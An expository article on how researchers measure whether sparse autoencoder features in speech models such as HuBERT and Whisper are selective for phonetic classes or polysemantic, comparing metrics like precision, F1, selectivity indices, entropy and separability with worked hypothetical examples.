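# Selective and polysemantic sparse autoencoder features in speech models

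## Speech models, phonetic classes and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger model as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers developed the method mainly on language models, and in 2025 and 2026 several applied it to speech models. Some of the resulting features are selective, firing mainly on one speech sound or on one class of sounds that speakers make in a similar way. Others fire on nearly every class. Some researchers interpret that breadth as polysemanticity, which means that a feature responds to several unrelated properties. The distinction is part of a larger question about whether speech models encode the differences between sounds in a few units or across many.

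### How speech models turn sound into vectors

Two models recur in this research, HuBERT and Whisper. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that learns from audio without transcripts. It takes in a raw waveform of 16,000 samples per second. Seven convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the signal, shorten it by a factor of 320, leaving one vector for each 20-millisecond step, or frame. A transformer then processes the sequence through a stack of layers in which each frame's vector can draw on the vectors of other frames. The base version has 12 such layers and vectors of 768 numbers; the large version has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024.

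To train the base model, Hsu and colleagues first sorted the frames of 960 hours of audiobooks into 100 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors. Every frame then had a cluster number. They hid stretches of ten frames and trained the transformer to predict the hidden frames' cluster numbers from the audio around them. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t \in M} \log p(z_t \mid \tilde{X}, t)$$

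where $M$ is the set of hidden frames, $z_t$ is the cluster number of frame $t$, and $\tilde{X}$ is the audio with the hidden stretches blanked out. For a second round they clustered the model's own sixth-layer vectors into 500 groups and trained again on those numbers. The clusters correlate with speech sounds, but no label in this procedure names a vowel or a stop, so any phonetic knowledge in the vectors is a by-product of guessing hidden audio. Hsu and colleagues also fine-tuned finished models on transcribed speech to output letters. A fine-tuned HuBERT has therefore had some training on text, which matters when a study examines its last layer.

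Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on transcribed speech from the start, using 680,000 hours of audio found on the internet with matching text. Its input is a spectrogram, which records the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 ms over 25 ms windows. Two convolutional layers halve the rate to one vector per 20 ms, so a 30-second segment becomes 1,500 vectors. A transformer encoder processes these vectors, and a separate decoder writes the transcript from the encoder's output. SAE studies of phonetic content examine the encoder. Unlike HuBERT, Whisper has no training target for individual frames, and its encoder learns only through the decoder's prediction of the transcript.

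In both models, each vector corresponds to a 20 ms frame, but the transformer layers mix in information from elsewhere in the recording. A feature may therefore fire on a frame because of the preceding sound or the surrounding word.

### Phones, phonemes and phonetic classes

A phone is a speech sound as a speaker produces it. A phoneme is a sound category that distinguishes words in a language. The "p" of "pin" comes with a puff of air and the "p" of "spin" does not, so they are two phones. Both count as the phoneme /p/ because no pair of English words differs only by the puff. /p/ and /b/ are different phonemes because swapping one for the other turns "pin" into "bin".

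Phoneticians group phones by the way speakers make them. These are the broad classes of English:

| Class | How speakers make it | English examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vowels | Air flows freely through an open mouth | the middle of "beat", "bat", "boot" |
| Stops | The tongue or lips block the air, then let it go | the start of "pin", "tin", "bin" |
| Fricatives | Air hisses through a narrow gap | the start of "fan", "sip", "ship" |
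| Affricates | A full block opens into a hiss | the start of "chip" and "jam" |
| Nasals | The mouth closes and air leaves through the nose | the start of "map", the end of "sing" |
| Liquids and glides | The tongue or lips narrow the passage without a hiss | the start of "lip", "rip", "wet", "yes" |

The classes differ greatly in size. English has only two affricates, and a recording contains far fewer affricate frames than vowel frames. The classes also overlap acoustically. An affricate begins like a stop and ends like a fricative, so a feature that responds to hissing noise will respond to both affricates and fricatives.

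Comparing features with phones requires a phone label for every frame, which forced alignment provides. It takes a recording and its transcript, looks up each word's phonemes in a pronouncing dictionary, and uses an acoustic model to find the start and end times that best fit the phoneme sequence to the sound. A 100 ms vowel covers about five frames. The labels are somewhat inaccurate at phone boundaries, where a frame can span two phones but gets only one label.

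With a vector and a label for each frame, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the vector while the speech model stays fixed. Probes show where in a model phonetic content is available. *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025), a study of singing technique, notes that earlier analysis of audio models consisted mainly of linear probing. In *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, Pasad (2025) used linear classifiers and several statistical measures of similarity to compare the layers of speech models with phone identity.

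A linear probe for affricates computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot x + b$, over all 768 or 1,024 numbers in the vector. Its accuracy can be high because one of those numbers tracks affricates closely or because hundreds of them each carry a little information about affricates, and the accuracy figure does not distinguish these cases. Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, adds that probes need annotated data and return only coarse scores, without identifying a unit whose activation could be followed over time.

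### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Examining a model's neurons one at a time fails in many networks because the neurons are polysemantic. In a speech model, for example, one neuron might respond both to "s" and to low-pitched voices. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) strictly defines a neuron as polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and if changing its activation alters the model's behaviour with respect to both. A table of activations by phonetic class can establish only the first condition.

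Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offer an explanation called the superposition hypothesis, in which a network represents each property of its input as a direction in the space of activations. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent more properties than it has neurons, but with some interference, so that when one property is present, others appear faintly present too. There is little interference if the properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because few of them are then present at once.

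Elhage and colleagues observed this in a small network that had to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were often present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

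Phones look like good candidates for storage in superposition, since a frame usually contains only one. A speaker's voice is a poorer candidate because it persists through a whole recording. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition, however, because a network with no more properties than neurons would also have them if the directions representing those properties lay at an angle to the neurons' axes. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats polysemanticity and superposition as related but distinct, with superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons.

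### The sparse autoencoder

If properties are sparse directions, a second network may be able to recover them. An SAE takes the activation vector $x$ of one frame, with $d$ numbers, and passes it through two steps. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

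The output $f(x)$ is the sparse code. It has $m$ entries, one per feature, and $m$ is several times larger than $d$. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature fires. Training adjusts both steps to make the reconstruction loss $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small. The full set of features is the dictionary. Parra's dictionary has 4,096 features for the 1,024 numbers in a HuBERT-large vector. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,144 features for HuBERT-base and Whisper-small, eight for each of the 768 numbers in their vectors.

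An SAE must limit L0, the number of features active on a frame, because training for reconstruction alone would not make the code sparse. SAE designs differ mainly in how they impose this limit.

The older method adds a penalty on the sum of the activations, the L1 norm:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

In this design $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more features to zero, but no formula gives the L0 for a particular $\lambda$, so researchers train several SAEs and compare them. Parra trained three, with $\lambda$ at 0.05, 0.09 and 0.1, and chose 0.09, aiming for about 3 per cent of features active, or some 123 per frame. The penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero, including those that should be large, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and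 evaluating sparse autoencoders*. In addition, the SAE can lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making $f_i$ small and the direction $d_i$ long. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, prevent this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. Comparing average activations between features therefore means little without knowing the lengths of their directions.

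TopK selection drops the penalty. The encoder computes all $m$ values, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

L0 is then $k$ on every frame. Makhzani and Frey (2013) tested the rule on images in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, and Gao and colleagues applied it to large language models. Its weakness is that a frame of silence has as many active features as a frame in which a vowel turns into a nasal.

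Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, loosened the rule by applying it to a batch of $n$ inputs together. BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest values in the whole batch, wherever they fall. *Priors in Time* (2025) writes this as a constraint on the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert f(x_j) \rVert_0 = k$$

where $\lVert f(x_j) \rVert_0$ is the L0 of input $j$. Suppose that $k$ is 2 and that the batch holds two frames, one with values 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 and another with 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from one frame and 2 and 1 from the other. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, which gives an L0 of three on one frame and one on the other. In tests on a language model, Bussmann and colleagues saw the count range from a single feature on some inputs to more than 80 on others.

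After training, a feature's activation should not depend on which other frames are in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold and set every activation below it to zero. The threshold is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. $k$ is then only the expected average L0, and the actual L0 can be higher or lower on audio unlike the training data.

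Aparin and colleagues tried several of these designs on speech models, found BatchTopK slightly better, and set $k$ to 50. The average feature fires on a share of frames equal to L0 divided by the dictionary size, which is about 3 per cent at Parra's target and 0.8 per cent in *AudioSAE*. Features in Parra's denser code have more chances to fire on several classes, so the two studies' counts of broadly active features are not directly comparable.

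None of these losses involves phones, and a low loss does not guarantee meaningful features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per input could reconstruct every input perfectly without revealing any structure. Some features may also be dead, meaning that they never fire. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on language models, up to 90 per cent of features died when they took no steps to prevent this.

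### Selective features and localised information

Researchers measure a feature's selectivity by checking which phones it fires on, using one of several formulas. Whether phonetic information is localised depends on the whole dictionary, because the information that distinguishes affricates from other sounds, for example, could be carried by a few features or spread across many. Papers often draw conclusions about localisation directly from the selectivity of individual features. Parra reports that many of the high-variance features in HuBERT activate across several classes, and concludes that HuBERT spreads phonetic information over many dimensions.

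A hypothetical dictionary of 1,001 features shows how much the answers can differ. Feature A fires on 60 per cent of affricate frames and on no other frames, so it is selective by any reasonable standard. Each of the other 1,000 features fires on 6 per cent of affricate frames and 3 per cent of all other frames, independently of the rest. If affricates fill 2 per cent of the audio, only about 4 per cent of the frames on which such a feature fires are affricates, so nobody inspecting it would call it an affricate detector.

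The number of the thousand other features active on a frame averages 60 during affricates and 30 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 5 to 8, so a cut-off of 44 correctly classifies about 99% of frames of either kind. These features can therefore identify nearly all affricate frames without feature A, while feature A alone misses 40% of them. The information is distributed even though the dictionary contains a perfectly selective feature. Real features do not fire independently, so a real count would separate the sounds less cleanly, but the argument does not depend on the exact numbers.

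Conversely, two features can together identify a phonetic class even if neither is selective for it. For example, if one feature fires throughout every stop and affricate, and another throughout every fricative and affricate, the two are active together only during affricates. Neither has to be polysemantic, since each may track a single property of the sound that occurs in more than one phonetic class: blocked airflow for the first feature and a hiss for the second.

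Parra's conclusion may be true of HuBERT, but features that respond to many phonetic classes do not establish it, and a feature that responds only to affricates would not refute it. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a direction controlling some behaviour in a language model may be only one of several places where the model represents the underlying concept.

Information can be "distributed" across features in two ways. Many features may hold copies of the same information, so any one of them is enough and deleting a few changes little. Or each may hold only a small part, as in the invented dictionary, so several are needed together. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to keep or remove whole sets of features and measure how well the sounds can still be told apart.

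## How selectivity is measured

Researchers calculate a feature's selectivity from its activation on each frame and that frame's phonetic label. They use different formulas, and the same feature can be classified as an affricate detector by one formula and as a vowel feature by another. In a hypothetical example of how this happens, a recording has 1,000 labelled frames and a feature fires on 48 of them.

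| Class | Frames | Frames on which the feature fires | Activation on those frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 450 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Fricatives | 200 | 0 | – |
| Stops | 150 | 0 | – |
| Nasals | 100 | 0 | – |
| Silence | 90 | 0 | – |
| Affricates | 10 | 8 | 2.0 |

### When a feature counts as active

The simplest rule treats a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero. This rule suits a sparse code, and Aparin and colleagues use it to compute how often features fire in speech, music and environmental sounds. It counts weak and strong activations equally. By this rule, the invented feature is active on all 48 frames.

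When Aparin and colleagues compared dictionaries trained from different random starts, they treated each recording as one BatchTopK batch. An activation of 0.3 could therefore count as active in a recording where most activations are weak but not in one where most are strong.

A fixed threshold removes activations below the same value in every recording. Aparin and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.1 by trial when they selected audio for automatic descriptions of features. The same threshold is stricter for some features than for others because their activations differ in scale. In the sixth and seventh layers of Whisper, many music features average between 3 and 6 when they fire, and speech features between about 0.5 and 2. A threshold of 0.1 is a fifth of a typical activation for the weakest of these speech features and a sixtieth for the strongest music features.

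Setting the threshold at each feature's own 99th percentile, the value that only 1 per cent of frames exceed, removes the problem of scale. For the invented feature, this leaves ten frames (eight affricates and two vowels), provided that the vowel activations vary slightly around 0.5 instead of tying. Every feature is then active on the same number of frames, which makes features easy to compare. But this threshold cannot reveal that a feature responds to all vowels, because ten frames are at most about 2 per cent of the 450 vowel frames.

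Another option is to rank units against each other within a frame. In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) count a neuron as active if it is in the top 1 per cent of its layer on that frame, because the neurons they study have no natural zero. The rule transfers poorly to a sparse code. The top 1 per cent of a 6,144-feature dictionary is 61 features, but only 50 fire on an average frame in *AudioSAE*, so on most frames the rule would exclude none of the features that fire.

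Measured selectivity also depends on whether one counts frames, vowels or whole recordings. At five frames per vowel, the 450 vowel frames come from 90 vowels. If the feature's 40 active vowel frames fill eight of these vowels, it fires during 9 per cent of vowels, but if they fall in 40 different vowels, it fires during 44 per cent. The effect is larger over whole recordings. A feature that fires independently on 1 per cent of frames will fire at least once in 99 per cent of ten-second recordings. Aparin and colleagues measured both frames and recordings and found that most features fire on fewer than 10 per cent of frames, while the share of recordings in which a feature fires ranges up to 100 per cent.

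### Class means and activation frequency

Let $f_t$ be the feature's activation on frame $t$, $N_c$ the number of frames of class $c$, and $n_c$ the number of those frames on which the feature is active. The class-mean activation is

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{t \in c} f_t$$

and the activation frequency is

$$p_c = \frac{n_c}{N_c}$$

Parra's chart of HuBERT features by phonetic class shows the mean activation for each class. For the invented feature, the mean is $8 \times 2.0 / 10 = 1.6$ for affricates and $40 \times 0.5 / 450 = 0.044$ for vowels, a ratio of 36 to 1. The activation frequencies are 0.8 and 0.089, a ratio of 9 to 1. The feature is an affricate detector by both measures, and neither measure depends on how common affricates are.

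The two ratios differ because a class mean combines frequency with strength. If every nonzero value counts as active, then $\mu_c = p_c \times m_c$, where $m_c$ is the average activation on the frames where the feature fires. A feature that fires at 0.1 on every vowel frame has the same vowel mean as one that fires at 10 on 1% of them. Class means therefore cannot distinguish a weak response to a whole class from a strong response to a few of its members. Frequencies can, but they count the activations of 0.5 and 2.0 equally.

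The mean of a rare class is also an average over few frames. One more active affricate frame would raise the affricate mean by 0.2, while one more active vowel frame would raise the vowel mean by about 0.001.

Some researchers combine strength and frequency in one score. In *AR&D*, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026) looked for the recordings that best represent each SAE feature in a language model that accepts audio. They scored each recording by multiplying the feature's mean activation by its coverage, the share of time steps on which the feature fires. They then named each feature from automatic captions of the chosen recordings and compared the names with the labels in a collection of sound events. The names matched with an F1 score (explained below) of 0.42 when they chose recordings by mean activation alone, 0.45 by coverage alone and 0.60 by the product.

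The mean already contains coverage as a factor, so the product equals coverage squared times strength. That weighting suits sounds such as rain or music, which can fill a recording. A phone lasts only a few frames, so even a feature that detects one phone perfectly will have low coverage in any recording of normal speech.

Aparin and colleagues assign a feature to speech, music or environmental sounds if it fires more often on that category than on either of the others by at least a set margin. At the frame level, they try margins of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.04. Applied to phonetic classes, this rule would accept the invented feature, whose gap is 0.71. It would reject a feature that fires on only 3 per cent of affricate frames, even if every frame it fires on is an affricate. Using differences in frequency therefore favours features that fire often, which few SAE features do.

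### Precision, recall and F1

Activation frequency gives the chance that the feature fires, given the class. Precision gives the chance of the class, given that the feature fires:

$$\text{precision}_c = \frac{n_c}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Aparin and colleagues attach phonemes to features using the majority-label rule, which assigns a label when its precision exceeds one half. Of the invented feature's 48 active frames, 40 are vowels, so precision is 0.83 for vowels and 0.17 for affricates. The rule therefore labels it a vowel feature, although it fires on 80 per cent of affricate frames and only 9 per cent of vowel frames.

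The reversal comes entirely from class size. Since $n_c = p_c N_c$, precision rises with the number of frames in the class. Affricates fill 10 of the 1,000 frames, so a feature gets the affricate label only if it fires on affricates at more than 99 times the rate at which it fires on everything else. For vowels, the rate needs to be only 1.2 times as high. The same 50 per cent threshold is therefore harder to meet for rare sounds than for common ones. If a feature fired at random, vowels would make up 45 per cent of its active frames, or almost 50 per cent if the researchers had dropped silence from the data.

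Dividing each frequency by the sum of the frequencies, $p_c / \sum_k p_k$, gives the precision the feature would have if all classes were equally common. For the invented feature, this adjusted precision is 0.9 for affricates. It describes the feature's response regardless of how often English speakers use affricates. The unadjusted precision is still the right one for using the feature on real speech, where most of its activations will be on vowels.

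Weighting frames by strength does not necessarily undo the effect of class size. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity*, a 2017 study of image networks, takes the images that activate a neuron most and weights each image's label by its relative activation. Over all 48 active frames, the invented feature's affricates contribute $8 \times 2.0 = 16$ and its vowels $40 \times 0.5 = 20$, so vowels still have 56 per cent of the weight. Over the ten strongest frames alone, affricates have 94 per cent. Examining only a feature's top activations, a common practice in work on SAEs, likewise shows what activates the feature most strongly but hides the weaker responses that may make up most of its activity. The 2017 study also takes a high index as a sign of a localist code and a low one as a sign of a distributed code, but the example of the 1,001 features shows the risk of drawing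 conclusions about a whole network from single units.

Recall is the share of a class's frames on which the feature fires. It is the same number as the activation frequency, 0.8 for affricates. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,n_c}{N_c + \sum_k n_k}$$

The invented feature is a poor detector of both affricates and vowels, with F1 scores of 0.28 and 0.16, because F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. Changing the threshold affects measured selectivity more than changing the formula does.

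| Rule for "active" | Active frames | Affricate precision | Affricate recall | Affricate F1 | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any nonzero value | 8 affricates, 40 vowels | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.28 | Vowel |
| Above the feature's 99th percentile | 8 affricates, 2 vowels | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Affricate |
| Above 1.0 | 8 affricates | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | Affricate |

A threshold of 1.0 works because the feature activates at different strengths for affricates and vowels, so the low precision under the first rule comes from ignoring activation strength. When Aparin and colleagues look for features that match a label such as laughter, they avoid fixing a threshold in advance by trying every value in steps of 0.1 between a feature's lowest and highest activation. They accept a match if F1 exceeds 0.5 at any of these thresholds. This is hard to achieve for a rare label, but a feature that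 fires on all 1,000 frames would pass for vowels with an F1 of 0.62, so F1 scores need to be compared with that of an always-active feature. The best of many thresholds will also perform better on the data used to choose it than on new data.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures selectivity without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen frame of the class has a higher activation than a randomly chosen frame from outside it, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023) scores its classifiers with a weighted form of AUC. The invented feature has an AUC of 0.90 for affricates and 0.54 for vowels. AUC does not depend on class size, which is also its weakness, because a feature with an AUC of 0.90 can still have a precision of 0.17.

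Recall and F1 can also understate how well an SAE captures a property, because the dictionary often splits one property among several features, which is called feature splitting. If two features each fire on a different half of the affricate frames and nowhere else, each has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, even though together they cover every affricate frame. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a language model's assistant persona, lowers its requirements for this reason. It assumes that a property is split among 2.5 features on average, based on earlier measurements of between 1.5 and 3, so each feature should fire on about 40 per cent of the relevant samples. If a word occurs about twice per sample and one activation is enough, the expected rate rises to $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, and the study sets its minimum at 60 per cent. The study has no comparable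 measurement for phones, so how far to lower a recall requirement for speech is a guess.

### Scores that compare all classes at once

The Fisher score compares the distance between two means with the spread around them. Aparin and colleagues rank features by it before testing what happens when they remove the top ones. Versions differ in how they weight the classes; a common form for one class against the rest is

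$$F_c = \frac{(\mu_c - \mu_{\text{rest}})^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the feature's activation on frames of class $c$. The invented feature scores 3.8 for affricates and 0.003 for vowels. Multiplying all its activations by ten would leave these figures unchanged, which makes Fisher scores comparable between features on different scales, unlike class means.

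If a sparse feature fires at one constant strength on a share $p$ of one class and never elsewhere, its Fisher score is $p/(1-p)$. Such a feature has perfect precision, but it scores 4 if it fires on 80 per cent of affricates and 0.11 if it fires on 10 per cent, so feature splitting lowers the Fisher score as heavily as it lowers recall. Because squaring the difference discards its direction, a feature that fires on everything except affricates can also score as high for affricates as one that fires only on them.

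A selectivity index condenses the class means into a number between 0 and 1. The version now common in work on neural networks comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who adapted it from indices that neuroscientists had used for the responses of brain cells:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

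Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest class mean and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean of the other class means. The index is 0 for a feature with the same mean for every class and 1 for a feature that fires on only one class. For the invented feature, the other five class means average 0.009, so the index is $(1.6 - 0.009)/(1.6 + 0.009) = 0.99$. Averaging over the other 990 frames instead of the five classes gives an index of 0.98.

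The index averages the responses to all classes other than the top one, which hides how those responses are distributed. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 for fricatives, 1 for affricates and 0 for the four remaining classes, as a detector of hissing noise might, and another has a mean of 1 for affricates and 0.2 for each of the other five. The average over the classes other than the top one is 0.2 for both features, so both score 0.67, even though the first responds to a single acoustic property and the second responds to every class. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), which uses the same index on image networks, repeats the caution.

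Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, whichever class that is. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When they trained image networks with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, the units had lower selectivity and higher mutual information than in networks without it. But mutual information has its own bias, towards common classes. In the 1,000-frame recording, a perfect vowel detector would provide 0.99 bits about the class and a perfect affricate detector only 0.08, because guessing "not an affricate" is already right 99 per cent of the time.

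Morcos and colleagues also tested whether networks depend on their selective units by setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring how much performance fell. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the drop in performance was 0.095, close to none. In a network trained on small colour photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. The units were neurons and groups of neurons in image networks, not SAE features in speech models, but the result shows that a high selectivity index is not evidence of importance without a separate test.

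Entropy over classes describes how widely a response is spread. It needs a share $q_c$ for each class, and the shares must add up to 1:

$$H = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c$$

Entropy is 0 bits if one class accounts for the whole response and $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits if six classes have equal shares. It separates the two features that the selectivity index scored alike. If each class's share is its mean divided by the sum of the class means, the hiss detector has an entropy of 1 bit and the feature with a small response everywhere has 2.16 bits.

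A feature's entropy depends on how the class shares are computed. For the invented feature, it is 0.18 bits if the shares come from class means, 0.47 from activation frequencies and 0.65 from counts of active frames. All three values are low enough to indicate a selective feature, but affricates have the largest share in the first two cases and vowels in the third. Reporting entropy without the dominant class can therefore hide a disagreement about which class that is. When the shares come from frame counts, the entropy should be compared with that of the labels, which is 2.10 bits here, rather than with the maximum of 2.58.

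### Comparing whole distributions

All of these scores reduce a feature's activations on a class to an average or a count. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that this overlooks features that fire for several concepts at clearly different strengths. They first used a coarser measure, taking the 80 units with the highest mean activation for each concept and computing how many were common to all concepts. For four parts of speech in the language model Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was about 38 per cent among the model's own neurons and 18 per cent among the features of an SAE with about 16,000 features. By this measure, a unit that fires at 0.5 for one concept and 2.0 for another may count as shared, even though one can tell which concept is present from how strongly the unit fires.

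Their replacement compares the full distributions. Let $g_c$ be the distribution of a feature's activation on class $c$, and let $M$ be the average of these distributions over the $k$ classes, with equal weight for each class. The separability of the feature is the normalised Jensen-Shannon distance

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_c H(g_c)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is again entropy, here over activation values. If all classes produce the same distribution, the average is no more uncertain than its parts and $D$ is 0. If no two classes ever produce the same value, $D$ is 1. Fereidouni and colleagues average $D$ over all the units of a layer. For parts of speech, this average was 0.343 for the model's neurons, 0.539 for the smaller SAE and 0.600 for one with about 65,000 features.

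The invented feature has a $D$ of only 0.43, counting zero as one of its values, despite a selectivity index of 0.99. This is because $D$ measures how well a feature distinguishes all the classes from each other. The feature is always zero for four of the six classes, so it cannot distinguish those classes from each other. A feature that fired at 1 for vowels, 2 for fricatives, 3 for stops and so on would reach the maximum $D$ of 1 even though it responds to every class, while a perfect affricate detector would score 0.50.

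Fereidouni and colleagues correct for this by assigning a $D$ of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept. With this correction, removing the 40 weak vowel activations from the invented feature would raise its score from 0.43 to 1, whereas the formula alone would lower it to 0.42. Conversely, one stray activation on a mislabelled frame at a phone boundary can cause a similarly large drop in the score.

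The separability score predicts how selectively a concept can be suppressed. Fereidouni and colleagues suppressed single concepts in two language models and measured how much more accuracy fell on the target concept than on others. This difference had a correlation of 0.77 with separability for methods that partially suppress activations. However, their data points mix SAEs with plain neurons, and SAEs scored higher on both measures, which would produce a correlation even if separability had no effect. The score also requires enough frames to estimate a distribution. Fereidouni and colleagues approximate distributions with histograms and note that finer bins are more accurate but take more computation. With ten affricate frames, finer bins also add noise, and two random samples of ten frames will look separable if the bins are narrow enough.

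### Scores that need no phonetic labels

Some measures of monosemanticity don't use class labels. Faisal and colleagues take the four recordings that best represent a feature and the four that represent it least, convert each to a vector with a separate audio model, and compute how similar the vectors in each group are. A feature scores high if the recordings in the first group are more similar to each other than those in the second, relative to the variation in both groups. Because the method compares whole recordings, it can identify a feature for sirens but would be less reliable for one for affricates, since the recordings may have nothing else in common.

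*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) compares inputs by the features active on them. It takes all the inputs on which a feature fires and computes the average similarity of every pair with an index from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described similarity in terms of common and distinctive properties:

$$\text{TI}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cap B| + \alpha\,|A \setminus B| + \beta\,|B \setminus A|}$$

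$A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active on the two inputs, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the penalty for a feature active on only one input. The measure works frame by frame, so it could be used on phones. Vowels, the more common class, would dominate again, because 780 of the 1,128 pairs among the invented feature's 48 active frames are pairs of vowels and only 28 are pairs of affricates. Frames from one speaker also share the features that track that speaker's voice, so a feature tied to a single voice could appear highly coherent.

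### Choosing the labels

A score that uses labels depends on the researchers' choice of labels. For example, a feature might fire on ten frames each of [p], [b] and [m]. With phoneme labels, the feature looks mixed because each label has a precision of 0.33, none has a majority, and the entropy is 1.58 bits. With the broad classes of English, it is two-thirds stop and one-third nasal, so the majority-label rule makes it a stop feature. With place-of-articulation labels, it is purely labial, with an entropy of zero, because speakers make all three sounds with the lips.

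Coarse labels can hide a selective feature. Lin and colleagues group phones into vowels, voiced consonants and unvoiced consonants. An affricate detector would look divided between two of these groups, because the affricate at the start of "chip" is unvoiced and the one at the start of "jam" is voiced. Phoneme labels treat the "p" of "pin" and the "p" of "spin" as the same sound, so they cannot identify a feature that fires only on the first. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* examines the puff of air that distinguishes the two in HuBERT, using one set of labels for the sounds as produced and another for the phonemes.

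Whether a feature counts as selective also depends on which categories are compared. Under the gap rule of Aparin and colleagues, a feature that fires equally often in speech and environmental sounds but not in music is assigned to neither speech nor environmental sounds, because the two frequencies are too close. They therefore repeated the comparison for each pair of domains, which shows that such a feature fires more often in both than in music. The same problem would arise for a feature that detects hiss, since it would fire on both fricatives and affricates.

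No single set of sound classes is correct for every feature, so a low selectivity score for phonemes is weak evidence of polysemanticity until researchers have also tried classes based on place, manner and voicing. They should choose those classes from phonetics before seeing the results, because almost any feature can look selective under some grouping invented afterwards.

### Controls

Shuffling the phone labels shows what score a feature would get if it were unrelated to phones. Morcos and colleagues shuffled image labels to create training sets that a network could only memorise, because shuffling kept the number of images per label but broke the link between images and labels. To test an SAE feature, researchers shuffle the phone labels many times, recompute the score each time and check how often it is at least as high as the score with the real labels.

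In speech, shuffling single frames can give a very different result from shuffling whole sounds. If single frames are shuffled, the chance that the invented feature's 48 active frames include eight or more of the ten affricate frames is below one in a billion. But neighbouring frames belong to the same sound and tend to activate the same features. If the recording consists of 200 sounds of five frames each, two of them affricates, and the feature fires during both affricates and eight vowels, then shuffling whole sounds places both affricates among the ten active sounds about once in 440 shuffles. In a dictionary of 6,144 features that each fired during ten random sounds, about 14 would fire during both affricates. The evidence that the feature detects affricates is therefore much weaker than its selectivity index of 0.99 suggests, and only data with more affricates can strengthen it.

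Those affricates should come from other people, because the two in the recording might belong to one speaker, or to one word such as "church", and the feature might track the voice or the word. To rule this out, a researcher chooses the threshold and the label on some speakers and computes the score on others. In their test with spoken letters, Aparin and colleagues split recordings of five people so that every speaker appeared in both the training and test sets. This prevents one speaker from dominating either set, but it cannot show whether a result holds for a new voice.

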